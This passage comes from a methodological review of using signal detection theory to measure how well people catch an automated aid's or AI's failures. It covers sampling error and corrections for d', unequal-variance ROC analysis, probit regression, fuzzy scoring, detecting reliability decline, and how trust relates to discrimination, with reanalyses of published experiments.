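People can also have evidence about the machine itself, such as its stated confidence, its explanations, and their experience of where it fails. Let g be the d' that someone could achieve from such evidence alone. If it is independent of her own evidence about the case, the formula for combining two sources gives

failure d' = √(D² + g²)

For the person with a D of 1.68, a g of 1 from evidence about the machine would raise failure d' to 1.96. The gain is modest because failure d' is the square root of D² + g².

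An AI's reported confidence is the most direct source of information about whether its answer is right. In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI should report its answer, its confidence in that answer, and how well its confidence has separated right answers from wrong ones in the past, which they call its metacognitive sensitivity. They distinguish this from general overconfidence or underconfidence, much as signal detection theory separates d' from c. An AI that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is neither overconfident nor underconfident, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which answers to reject. Lee and colleagues present an argument and a framework for experiments, not new data, and they accept that people may fail to use even good confidence reports.

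In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested the idea with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of dots in four colours and judged which colour was most common. Each person worked with one of five AIs. In each of 100 trials, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own before learning the correct answer. The researchers measured each AI's metacognitive sensitivity as the chance that it would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The table converts this to g.

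| AI's accuracy | Metacognitive sensitivity | g | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | .50 | 0 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | .76 | 1.0 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | .89 | 1.7 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | .99 | 3.3 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | .99 | 3.3 | 57% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, people did better as its confidence became more informative. The least accurate AI helped them as much as the best of the others, because they could tell when to ignore it. They could still have gained more from the confidence ratings. With the fourth AI, someone who followed it only when it was right and otherwise kept her own answer would have been right about 84% of the time, assuming independent errors. Li and Steyvers did not report failure d', but people probably couldn't have gained this much without becoming better at telling right advice from wrong.

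In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles. The confidence was "calibrated" on eight puzzles (high for right advice, low for wrong advice), "miscalibrated" on seven (the reverse) and medium on the other five. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles but by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones, where people more often accepted wrong advice labelled high-confidence and rejected right advice labelled low-confidence.

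This is good evidence that people use stated confidence to decide what to accept, but not that they can tell when that confidence is trustworthy. Each participant saw both kinds of puzzle, and the high and low labels matched the facts on only eight of the 15 puzzles, so the labels were almost uninformative over the whole task. People who followed them would have had a high failure d' on one set of puzzles, a low one on the other and little gain overall. The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge.

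Participants in other studies, such as the experiments with coloured dots, made no use of an aid's confidence. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, likewise found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated task where students steered a ship away from a collision. The format may matter, as the dot experiments gave readings such as "Orange 2.14", while Li and Steyvers used a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence also raises failure d' only if it gives people information they don't already have, and in the ship task the estimates were related to how hard each problem was, which participants could partly see for themselves.

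The evidence that explanations raise d' is weaker than the evidence for confidence. Berger and colleagues found no clear change in d' when the AI explained its advice, and Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations made wrong advice more convincing. An explanation that is equally persuasive for right and wrong answers makes people more willing to accept both, which changes the criterion c but not d'.

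Experience can change either measure. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes earlier studies in which people judged an AI less accurate after it failed on easy tasks than after it failed on hard ones. A lower opinion of the AI in general would make people more willing to reject any of its outputs, but d' would rise only if they learned which outputs to suspect.

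For example, suppose an aid is right on 99% of easy cases and 81% of hard ones, and half of the cases are hard. Someone who never examines the evidence rejects 5% of outputs on easy cases and 25% on hard ones. She catches 24% of failures and rejects 14% of correct outputs. Her failure d' is 0.37, and it comes entirely from knowing that the aid is less reliable on hard cases. But she is less accurate than someone who accepts everything, because most of the outputs she rejects are correct. Her knowledge is more useful for deciding which cases to double-check. Participants in the ship task similarly followed the aid less on harder problems, where it was less reliable.

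### Separating task skill from knowledge of the machine

To find out how much of failure d' comes from judging the machine, researchers need an unaided baseline on the same items. They can score each unaided answer as if it were a response to the aid, counting a disagreement with the aid's output as a rejection. This gives the failure d' that task skill alone would produce, and it accounts for cases that are hard for both person and aid. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment with part of this design, in which participants sorted products by length without help before doing the same job with an alarm system. Such a baseline measures skill at the task, but it captures shared errors only if the items are the same with and without the aid.

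Comparisons between groups can mislead without such a baseline. In Chavaillaz and colleagues' X-ray task, certified screeners scored 2.31 for detection and novices scored 1.32. Under the assumptions of the derivation, the screeners' failure d' would also be about one unit higher than the novices', even if they knew no more about the aid.

To separate the harm that an aid's verdict does to people's reasoning from the help that its confidence provides, researchers need a baseline, some participants who see only the verdict, and others who see the verdict with the confidence. Suppose that failure d' is 1.68 at baseline, 1.50 with the verdict alone and 1.90 with both. The verdict lowered d' by 0.18, perhaps because people examined the cases less carefully, and the confidence then raised it by 0.40. A researcher who compared only the baseline with the final figure would find a gain of 0.22 and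 miss both effects. By the formula for combining evidence, the rise from 1.50 to 1.90 corresponds to a g of 1.17.

If people see the same items twice, they may remember their first answers. Asking for an answer immediately before showing the advice avoids reliance on memory, but it may commit people to that answer or make them think harder than they otherwise would. Giving the items to a separate group without advice shows how hard each item is, but not how skilled each person in the aided group is.

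## Can d' be estimated when failures are rare, uneven or partial?

A difference of 0.18 in failure d', like the one in that example, is hard to measure because d' can be estimated precisely only when people have seen the aid fail many times, and good aids rarely fail. An aid that is right 99% of the time makes 50 errors in 5,000 outputs, and a participant who spent ten seconds on each output would need nearly 14 hours to see them all. Researchers can make the aid fail more often, but then they are no longer studying how people treat a reliable aid.

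### Ten failures in a hundred outputs

H and F are proportions from limited samples, so any d' calculated from them has a sampling error. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, tests the standard approximation for its size, which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967. For a proportion p from n outputs,

variance of z(p) ≈ p(1 − p) / (n × φ²)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z(p). The variance of d' is the sum of this quantity for H and for F.

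Suppose a person checks 100 outputs and rejects 7 of the 10 faulty ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones. H is .70, F is .10 and d' is 1.81. The height of the curve is 0.3477 at z(.70) and 0.1755 at z(.10), so the variance is

.21/(10 × 0.3477²) + .09/(90 × 0.1755²) = 0.174 + 0.032 = 0.206

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 0.45. The ten failures contribute 84% of the variance, so adding more correct outputs would barely reduce the standard error.

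| Faulty outputs | Correct outputs | Standard error of d' | 95% interval around 1.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.92 to 2.70 |
| 10 | 900 | 0.42 | 0.98 to 2.63 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.31 | 1.21 to 2.40 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.19 | 1.43 to 2.19 |

With ten failures, the interval runs from the d' of a poor checker to that of a very good one. For a single person's data, Miller advises at least 60 trials of each kind when d' is between 0 and 2, and 100 to 200 when it is between 2 and 3. He considered only equal numbers of each kind, which an experiment with a reliable aid will not have.

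Group averages are more precise than estimates for individuals. If about 50 people each check 100 outputs in each of two conditions, a difference of 0.18 in average d' is twice its standard error, assuming the effect is the same size for everyone. So rare failures are a more serious problem for studies of individuals than for comparisons of conditions.

But averaging doesn't remove the bias that small samples introduce into d'. In one of Miller's simulations, everyone had a true d' of 2.56, but half the participants completed 20 trials of each kind and the other half 80. The group with fewer trials appeared significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of the simulated experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Comparing a reliable aid with an unreliable one over the same number of outputs carries a similar risk, since people see fewer failures from the reliable aid.

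### People who accept everything

Small samples also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, which have no finite z. Researchers must adjust the rates, drop the person or repeat the test. Miller shows how much the choice can matter. With a true d' of 2.5 and eight trials of each kind, the average estimate is 2.39 if researchers replace a count of 0 with 0.5 and a perfect count with the maximum minus 0.5. It is 4.58 if they use 0.0001 instead of 0.5, and 1.91 if they leave out the extreme cases. In a trust experiment, leaving them out would also remove the people who accept everything, who may be the ones the researchers most want to study.

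The most common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of outputs, separately for faulty and correct outputs, even if no rate is extreme. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, calls this the log-linear rule and compares it with changing only the extreme rates. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d', while the other method could err in either direction. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, also favour adding a constant between 0.25 and 0.5 to every count.

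Both methods work worst when people strongly prefer one response. Hautus simulated observers with a true d' of 1 who said "signal" on 95% of the trials that had no signal. Over 100 trials, their estimated d' averaged 0.56 when he corrected only the extreme rates. The calculation is symmetrical, so a test this short would, on average, underestimate d' by the same amount for someone who trusts an aid so much that she rejects only 5% of its faulty outputs and 0.4% of its correct ones.

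When failures are rarer than correct outputs, the log-linear rule can also overestimate d'. Suppose someone accepts all 100 outputs, 10 of them faulty. H and F are both 0, so d' should be 0. The correction changes H to 0.5/11, or .045, and F to 0.5/91, or .005. This raises d' to 0.85, although the person may not have looked at any of the outputs. The increase occurs because adding half a rejection raises the rate more among 10 outputs than among 90.

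| Faulty outputs in 100 | d' after the usual correction for a person who accepts everything |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.90 |

A researcher who compared aids of different reliability could therefore conclude that people become more discerning as the aid improves, when in fact more of them have stopped checking. The pharmacist who copied all 100 of the aid's recommendations, 18 of them wrong, would get a failure d' of 0.57. Someone who rejected all 100 would get −0.57.

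The artefact disappears if the researcher makes the additions proportional to each kind of output's share of the total. With 10% of outputs faulty, the researcher adds 0.1 to the number of faulty outputs rejected and 0.2 to the number of faulty outputs, and adds 0.9 and 1.8 to the corresponding counts for correct outputs. H is then 0.1/10.2 and F is 0.9/91.8, both .0098, so d' is 0. When the two kinds are equally common, this method is the same as the usual rule.

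The weighted version, however, hardly corrects a perfect score on a small number of failures. A person who rejects all 10 faulty outputs and 9 of the 90 correct ones has a d' of 2.95 under the usual rule and 3.57 under the weighted one. The data don't show which is closer to the person's true sensitivity. *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task* compares three general families of correction and finds that an "adaptive" log-linear version is among the best, but no correction can make up for having too few failures. Researchers should at least report how many people had extreme rates and whether their conclusions hold under a different correction.

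When each person makes only a few judgements, the log-linear correction can largely determine their d', as an experiment on telling humans from AI shows. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people chat in groups of three and then judge whether each of their two teammates was a human or an AI. Pooled over all 1,572 judgements, d' was 0.12, not significantly above zero. They also calculated d' for each participant with the log-linear correction, and took the clustering of scores around zero as evidence that the average wasn't hiding a minority of good detectors. But someone who judged one AI and one human could score only −1.35, 0 or 1.35, the last for getting both right. The pooled result is sound, but two judgements per person are far too few to rule out a skilled minority.

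### Curves of different widths

One pair of rates, H and F, isn't enough to test the assumption that the "faulty" and "correct" curves are equally wide, because d' and c can always be chosen to match both rates exactly.

The curves may differ in spread because an aid's errors may range from the absurd to the barely noticeable, while its correct outputs may all look much the same. Suppose the evidence for faulty outputs averages 2 units more than for correct ones, with a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1. The table shows one person at three cut-offs, measured from the peak of the "correct" curve.

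| Cut-off | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .95 | .50 | 1.60 |
| 1 | .79 | .16 | 1.80 |
| 2 | .50 | .02 | 2.00 |

As with the baggage screeners, her d' rises as she becomes more reluctant to reject, even though her ability doesn't change. People tend to be more reluctant to reject the outputs of a reliable aid, so the resulting rise in d' could be mistaken for an improvement in their ability to spot its errors.

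Researchers can test the assumption with confidence ratings. Participants rate each output on a scale, for example from 1 ("certainly right") to 6 ("certainly wrong"). The researcher calculates H and F counting only the highest rating as a rejection, then repeats this with the top two ratings, the top three, and so on up to the top five. This gives five pairs of rates, one for each cut-off. Plotting H against F produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Plotting z(H) against z(F) instead gives a straight line if both underlying curves are normal. The line's slope, s, is the width of the "correct" curve divided by that of the "faulty" one, so a slope of 1 supports the use of d'.

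When the slope is not 1, an index called dₐ replaces d':

dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

For the person in the table, s is 0.8 and dₐ is 1.77 at all three cut-offs. If s is 1, the formula gives d'.

Another option is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Here it is .89. Researchers can calculate it by joining the points with straight lines, without assuming any shape for the two curves, although a few widely spaced points will make the estimate somewhat too low. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* compares several signal detection measures and reports that those based on area were the most consistent.

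Ratings also make extreme rates less common, since researchers can merge neighbouring categories that have no responses, as Hautus recommends. But ten faulty outputs spread over six ratings average fewer than two per rating, so a researcher could estimate s for a group but hardly for one person. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Don't use d′ for visual detection*, argue that the evidence is usually more variable when a target is present, and propose using response times to fit curves of unequal width. Computers record response times anyway, but a person may accept an aid's output quickly either because it looked right or because they didn't check it.

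Researchers who want to avoid the normal curves but have only one pair of rates sometimes use A' ("A-prime"). When H is at least as large as F, it is

A' = .5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use A' to score the explanations that accompany film recommendations, and describe it as nonparametric. A' estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point. Many different curves pass through that point, so the formula has to assume a shape, though this assumption is less explicit than the one behind d'. Suppose the evidence for faulty and correct outputs follows two normal distributions of equal width, with a d' of 2 and a true area of .92. A person with a neutral cut-off has an A' of .91. If she becomes reluctant and rejects only 31% of faulty outputs and 0.6% of correct ones, her d'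 is still 2 but her A' falls to .82. A' would therefore make people who trust the aid look less able than they are.

### Pooling people without averaging their rates

With few failures per person, researchers may want to average everyone's H and F before converting them to d'. This gives the wrong d' if people have different cut-offs, for example if two people both have a d' of 2 but one is reluctant to reject outputs and the other rejects them readily.

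| | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant (c = +1) | .50 | .02 | 2.00 |
| Ready (c = −1) | .98 | .50 | 2.00 |
| Average of their rates | .74 | .26 | 1.28 |

The average doesn't describe either person. Mixing two cut-offs lowers pooled d' just as noisier evidence would, because we can't tell from the pooled data whether an output was called a failure because it looked suspicious or because it went to the more suspicious person. If an intervention made people's cut-offs more alike, pooled d' would rise even if nobody had become better at spotting failures.

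Probit regression avoids this by estimating everyone's cut-offs and sensitivities together. It predicts each single decision:

probability of rejecting = Φ(a + b × faulty)

Here "faulty" is 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a correct one, and Φ is again the reverse of z. The model gives z(F) as a and z(H) as a + b. Their difference, b, is d', and c is −(a + b/2). To test whether explanations raise sensitivity, the researcher adds a term for explanations and another for explanations multiplied by "faulty". The coefficient of the second term is the change in d'.

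The model can estimate a and b separately for each participant, assuming they vary around a group average. It pulls the estimates for people with little data towards that average, so researchers no longer have to apply an arbitrary correction when someone catches all five of the failures she saw. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* explains how to fit such models with free software. When a person has seen few failures, her estimate still depends heavily on the group, so the method is better for comparing conditions than for certifying an individual overseer.

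Items need similar treatment. If 200 people all see the same ten failures, the researchers learn a lot about those ten but little about the aid's failures in general. If the difficulty of failures varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the scale of d', the choice of ten failures adds a standard error of 0.6/√10, or 0.19, which recruiting more people doesn't reduce. Giving each item its own effect lets the model account for this uncertainty. If possible, different participants should also see different failures.

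Once item effects are added, the model separates differences between items from the remaining noise, and b measures sensitivity relative to that remaining noise alone. If both kinds of item vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, a b of 2.0 corresponds to an ordinary d', calculated across all items, of 2.0/√(1 + 0.6²), or about 1.71. A b from one study is therefore not directly comparable with an ordinary d' from another, since the two can differ even if people performed identically.

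### Rare failures make people more reluctant to reject

People who search for something rare, such as a weapon in a bag, miss it more often than people who search for something common. Studies of visual search attribute most of this effect to a shift in criterion and much less to a loss of sensitivity. The rule for the ideal cut-off also gives a higher criterion when failures are rarer. Under that rule, the skilled checker with a d' of 2 should catch 32% of failures when the aid is right 95% of the time, but only 10% when it is right 99% of the time.

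This makes the statistical problem worse. If she checks 100 outputs from the 95% aid, she has a 15% chance of catching none of the five failures and an 8% chance of accepting all 100 outputs, which would give her the same results as someone who never looked.

In some experiments, the aid works perfectly until it fails once, near the end. This is a realistic test of how people react to a failure they have no reason to expect. But each person's H is either 0 or 1, so the experiment can't provide an individual d'. A miss is also weak evidence of complacency, since the skilled checker with a 99% aid should miss the failure nine times in ten. If 14 of 40 people catch it, the group's hit rate is 35%, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 50%. The researchers could compute a d' from this and the group's false-alarm rate, but it would have the defect of all pooled rates.

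Showing each person several failures would change what is being measured, because people who have just seen the aid fail expect more failures and will probably have a lower cut-off for the next one. Researchers have to choose between measuring the response to a first failure, which requires many people and yields only a catch rate, and measuring d', which requires failures to be common enough for people to expect them. One compromise is to follow a long session in which the aid almost never fails with a separate test that contains many failures. The test can measure how well people tell faulty outputs from correct ones, but the cut-off they used in the main session has to be estimated from that session's data.

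### Outputs that are partly wrong

d' allows only two categories, so a partly wrong output has to count as either correct or faulty. If an AI summary of a patient's record gets the diagnosis right but one date wrong, calling it faulty treats the date as seriously as a wrong diagnosis, while calling it correct ignores the error. For the same reason, the AI's "unsure" verdicts on true headlines counted simply as errors in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

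*Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) proposed letting events belong to a category by degrees. It gives the example of air traffic control, where two aircraft are legally in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller may see 8 miles as a sign of danger in busy airspace with many planes climbing and descending, yet may not worry much about 6 miles in level flight. Under a strict cut-off at 5 miles, her caution in the busy airspace would count as a false alarm.

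Their method gives each event a value s between 0 and 1 for how much of a signal it is, and each response a value r for how strongly the person reports one. Applied to automation failures, s is how faulty the output is and r is how fully the person rejects it. The usual rules then divide each trial among the four outcomes:

hit = the smaller of s and r

miss = s − r, if positive

false alarm = r − s, if positive

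correct rejection = the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r

Suppose that a doctor can accept a summary (r = 0), send it back for correction (0.5) or discard it (1).

| Summary | s | r | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis, sent back | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong date, sent back | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Correct, sent back | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
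| Correct, accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H is the total hits divided by the total of s, or 0.8/1.3 = .62. F is the total false alarms divided by the total of 1 − s, or 0.7/2.7 = .26. These give a d' of 0.94, although a real test would need far more than four summaries.

The result depends on who decides that a wrong date is worth 0.3. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that such values often look somewhat arbitrary, but argue that this is less of a problem when the values come from a physical quantity such as the distance between aircraft. No physical quantity measures how serious an error in a text is. Son and Bolton faced a similar choice with explanations that make two claims: that a film has some feature and that the user likes that feature. When only one claim is right, they score the explanation as an error under a restrictive rule and as a success under a permissive one.

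Fuzzy scoring also penalizes people who can only accept or reject. If an output has an s of 0.3, rejecting it counts as 0.7 of a false alarm and accepting it counts as 0.3 of a miss, so even a perfect judge can't reach an H of 1 and an F of 0. The formula for the standard error doesn't apply to fuzzy rates because they are not simple proportions of trials.

It would be simpler to break many AI outputs into separate claims and ask people to accept or reject each one. A single claim is closer to being entirely right or entirely wrong than a whole output is, so ordinary d' applies. One false claim in a ten-claim summary also provides a failure without making the whole summary worthless. Claims from the same summary are not independent, so the regression would need an effect for each summary.

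### Noticing a gradual decline

Sometimes the fault affects the whole system. For example, a dirty camera lens or a slow change in the cases an AI receives can lower an aid's accuracy from 90% to 80%. A person can't tell this from any single output, because the aid made errors before, so they have to detect a change in how often it fails.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios. In each scenario, they spent at least 60 training trials learning how reliable the aid was, then checked another 100 outputs and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought its reliability had dropped permanently. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90%, then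 either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Its errors were either false alarms or misses.

Tan and colleagues estimated how large a drop in reliability would make people report a failure half the time. After 100 outputs, this threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. After only 20 outputs, the thresholds were 18.2 and 15.7 points, but these are extrapolations because no drop in the experiment exceeded 10 points. They conclude that high initial reliability raises the threshold once people have watched long enough, which fits the idea that people dismiss a good aid's early errors as bad luck.

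A threshold of this kind depends on both sensitivity and readiness to press the button. The fitted curves also show how likely a typical participant is to report a failure when nothing has changed, so the two can be separated. In the table, a hit is a report of a 10-point drop, and a false alarm is a report when there was no drop.

| Initial reliability | Outputs seen | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' for the decline | c |
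|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 14% | 2% | 1.04 | +1.61 |
| 75% | 100 | 91% | 31% | 1.84 | −0.43 |
| 90% | 20 | 14% | 1% | 1.42 | +1.81 |
| 90% | 100 | 94% | 9% | 2.93 | −0.10 |

People were better at detecting a drop in the more reliable aid, even though its threshold was higher. The 75% aid had a low threshold partly because people often reported a failure when there was none. The thresholds also fell over time because people gathered more evidence, which raised d', and had more opportunities to press the button, which lowered c.

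The advantage of the 90% aid is partly arithmetic. A drop from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, from about 10 to 20 in 100 outputs. A drop from 75% to 65% raises it from about 25 to 35, and the count also varies more by chance. If errors occur independently, someone who counted them perfectly would detect the decline with a d' of about 2.8 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. But people can only count the errors they notice, so failure d' limits how well they can detect a decline.

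The precision of d' for noticing a decline depends on the number of scenarios, not the number of outputs. Each participant checked 1,200 outputs after training but saw only four scenarios with no drop and four with a 10-point drop. Tan and colleagues could draw conclusions about the group by fitting all 60 participants' data together, using a model closely related to probit regression. An individual's d' for noticing a decline would be even less certain than a failure d' estimated from ten failures.

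## How trust relates to the ability to discriminate failures

Someone who can judge how often an aid fails, and who notices when it gets worse, should also know how far to trust it. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* describes calibration as the accuracy of a trust judgement, so trust is well calibrated when it matches the aid's real quality. Many experiments on trust in automation test the hypothesis that people with well-calibrated trust are better at catching the aid's failures. Signal detection theory predicts only a loose connection between the two, even though people who trust too much stop checking and people who trust too little reject good outputs.

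### Average trust and trust in a single output

If trust works by raising the evidence a person wants before she rejects an output, her average trust sets her criterion, c, and has no effect on her failure d'. When her trust perfectly matches the aid's reliability, her criterion is ideal for that aid. A person who is right 80% of the time on her own would then catch 51% of the failures of an aid that is right 80% of the time, and 32% of the failures of an aid that is right 90% of the time. People of the same ability who trust either aid less than its reliability warrants would catch more of its failures, but their decisions would be less accurate overall.

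Trust can raise d' only if it varies from one output to the next in a useful way. Let D be the d' that her evidence about the case would give her at a fixed level of trust. Let her trust vary with a standard deviation of τ on the same scale, and let it be higher by δ, on average, when the output is correct. Then

failure d' = (D + δ) / √(1 + τ²)

The numerator grows if she trusts correct outputs more than faulty ones, while the denominator grows with any variation in her trust, useful or not. The table shows what happens with the 90% aid when her average trust is ideal and D is 1.68.

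| Trust from output to output | Failures caught | Correct outputs rejected | Right decisions | Failure d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 32% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 1.68 |
| Varies at random (τ = 0.5, δ = 0) | 34% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 1.51 |
| Higher for correct outputs (τ = 0.5, δ = 0.5) | 42% | 1.6% | 92.8% | 1.95 |

An end-of-session questionnaire could give the same trust score in all three rows. Trust that drops after each failure and slowly recovers belongs in the second row, unless the aid's failures come in clusters.

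Average trust can affect d' in one way. If people trust an aid so much that they stop looking at the evidence, D falls. Any link between trust and failure d' should therefore appear mainly among people who have stopped checking.

### Calibrated trust and noisy scores

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, used an X-ray screening task to test whether people with well-calibrated trust use an automated aid more effectively. They compared three definitions of calibrated trust and found only weak associations with people's performance and their ability to identify the aid's errors. The definition matters because someone can judge an aid's reliability correctly on average but fail to adjust when it changes, while someone else might adjust in the right direction after starting with a very inaccurate estimate.

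Weak associations between d' and trust fit the theory, but noisy measurement could also produce them. With ten failures in 100 outputs, one person's d' has a standard error of about 0.45. If people's true d' varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, only 55% of the variance in measured d' reflects real differences between them. A true correlation of .50 between d' and calibrated trust would then shrink to .37. Using the share of failures caught instead of d' would also mix sensitivity with the criterion.

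### A better aid raises both trust and task d'

Trust and task d' can rise together simply because some participants have a better aid. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, 80 students sorted products by length. Their average task d' was 1.79 without help. Half then worked with an aid more sensitive than they were, and half with one less sensitive than they were. Half of each group learned after every test decision whether they had been right. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale after 80 training trials with the aid and again after 200 test trials.

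| Aid's d' | Feedback during the test | Task d' with the aid | Trust after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Yes | 2.48 | 3.4 |
| 2.6 | No | 2.00 | 3.3 |
| 1.05 | Yes | 1.61 | 2.1 |
| 1.05 | No | 1.60 | 2.4 |

Students who trusted the aid more after training had a higher task d' in the test (r = .32), and the researchers conclude that trust can predict performance. But the correlation seems to pool users of both aids. We calculate from the published statistics that aid quality correlated about .55 with trust and .57 with task d'. Multiplying these gives .31, the correlation we would expect if trust and d' were unrelated among people using the same aid.

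Feedback raised task d' from 2.00 to 2.48 among people with the better aid, but it didn't significantly change their trust, even though the paper's abstract lists higher trust as a benefit of feedback. Feedback did change how far people moved their cut-offs to follow the aid.

The weaker aid made people worse than they had been alone, even though they had little trust in it. The researchers say that participants should have ignored it, since it was less sensitive than they were. In the contingent criterion model, though, even a weak aid helps if its errors are independent of the person's. Participants' modest shifts in cut-off should have raised their task d' to nearly 2.0. Their score of 1.6 implies that their failure d' fell to about 1.4. They may have examined the products less carefully, shifted their cut-offs inconsistently from trial to trial, or become tired.

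### Trusting an aid that is better than its user

Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, had students judge whether a flight route would come within 20 nautical miles of dangerous weather. Their analysis covers 324 people. One group saw only radar images, while three others also saw a risk estimate, such as 37%, with low, moderate or high accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A score of zero is perfect, and always answering 50% gives .25.

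Task d' rose with the accuracy of the estimates, and people's criterion changed too. On a 12-item scale at the end of the session, average trust was 4.02 with the low-accuracy estimates, 4.57 with the moderate ones and 4.58 with the best ones. People using the best estimates made better judgements than those using the moderate ones, but reported about the same level of trust.

Within each group, Parmar and Thomas compared trust with the Brier scores of people's own confidence ratings, not with d'. A negative correlation means people with more trust made better judgements.

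| Risk estimates | Average Brier score of participants | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | .24 | .03 |
| Low accuracy | .22 | −.16 |
| Moderate accuracy | .18 | −.26 |
| High accuracy | .14 | −.53 |

Parmar and Thomas suggest that people may have to reach a certain level of accuracy themselves before they trust a tool. A simpler explanation is that the best tool was far more accurate than its users, with a Brier score of .04, so anyone who trusted it enough to copy it would have done very well. Neither explanation requires people who trusted the tool more to be better at noticing when it was wrong. The trust scores are also incomplete because 27 people never opened the questionnaire and many skipped the items about distrust.

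A correlation between trust and accuracy doesn't show that people who trust an aid more are better at detecting its errors. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people compared pairs of faces with the help of an aid that was right on 38 of 40 pairs (95%). Trust correlated only .25 with accuracy (6% of the variance). People were much less accurate alone than the aid was, so they could have improved just by accepting more of its answers.

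Among the 37 participants who were right exactly 95% of the time, eight had accepted every answer and so had a failure d' of 0. Another eight had corrected both of the aid's errors but also overturned two correct answers, only about 5% of the correct outputs. Both groups count as equally successful in a correlation between trust and accuracy.

### Graded alarms in the subway

In the subway screening experiment, Zhou asked participants about five aspects of trust after each block of 100 images. Besides the simple and graded alarms, participants used an aid that hid every image it classified as safe. Zhou reports that trust rose and fell with performance, and that participants preferred graded alarms at 70% reliability and the image-hiding aid at 90%. But only one of the 15 comparisons between types of aid was significant. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the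 chance of at least one significant result would be 54%.

The evidence on task d' is stronger but still limited. The effect of alarm type depended on reliability (F(2, 15) = 7.05, p = .007). At 90% reliability, people's d' was about 2.84 with simple alarms but only 1.87 with graded ones, below the aid's own score. The 15 error degrees of freedom correspond to 18 people in three groups, but Zhou recruited 21 and explains why only one was excluded.

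The size of the drop is puzzling. In 100 images, the 90% aid gave a confident message on 84 and was wrong on four of these. Someone who followed every confident message and guessed on the other 16 images would have had a d' of about 2.3, compared with the group's 1.87. Participants therefore seem to have overruled some confident messages, perhaps because the uncertain ones made them doubt the whole system. However, the group had only six people, and a 95% interval around its d' runs from about 1.4 to 2.4, so the shortfall may be partly due to chance.

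### More trust in the same aid

Experiments that change only the aid can't separate trust from the aid's quality. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) also changed what people knew about the aid. They had 70 adults look for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The aid made different errors in its two settings, but in both it was right 83% of the time and had a d' of 2.00.

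| Setting | False alarms (of 50 images without a mine) | Missed mines (of 50) | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 6 | 11 | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 12 | 5 | 79% | 88% |

All participants used the aid at both settings, but only half were told which setting was in use and how often it raised false alarms. The informed group reported slightly more trust in the aid (p = .040), and trust did not differ between the two settings. This information had no significant effect on participants' task d'.

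Information about an aid's overall error rates should instead affect the criterion (c), and it did. Uninformed people became more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms, with c falling from 1.12 to 1.01. In the informed group, c fell only from 1.12 to 1.09, which was not significant.

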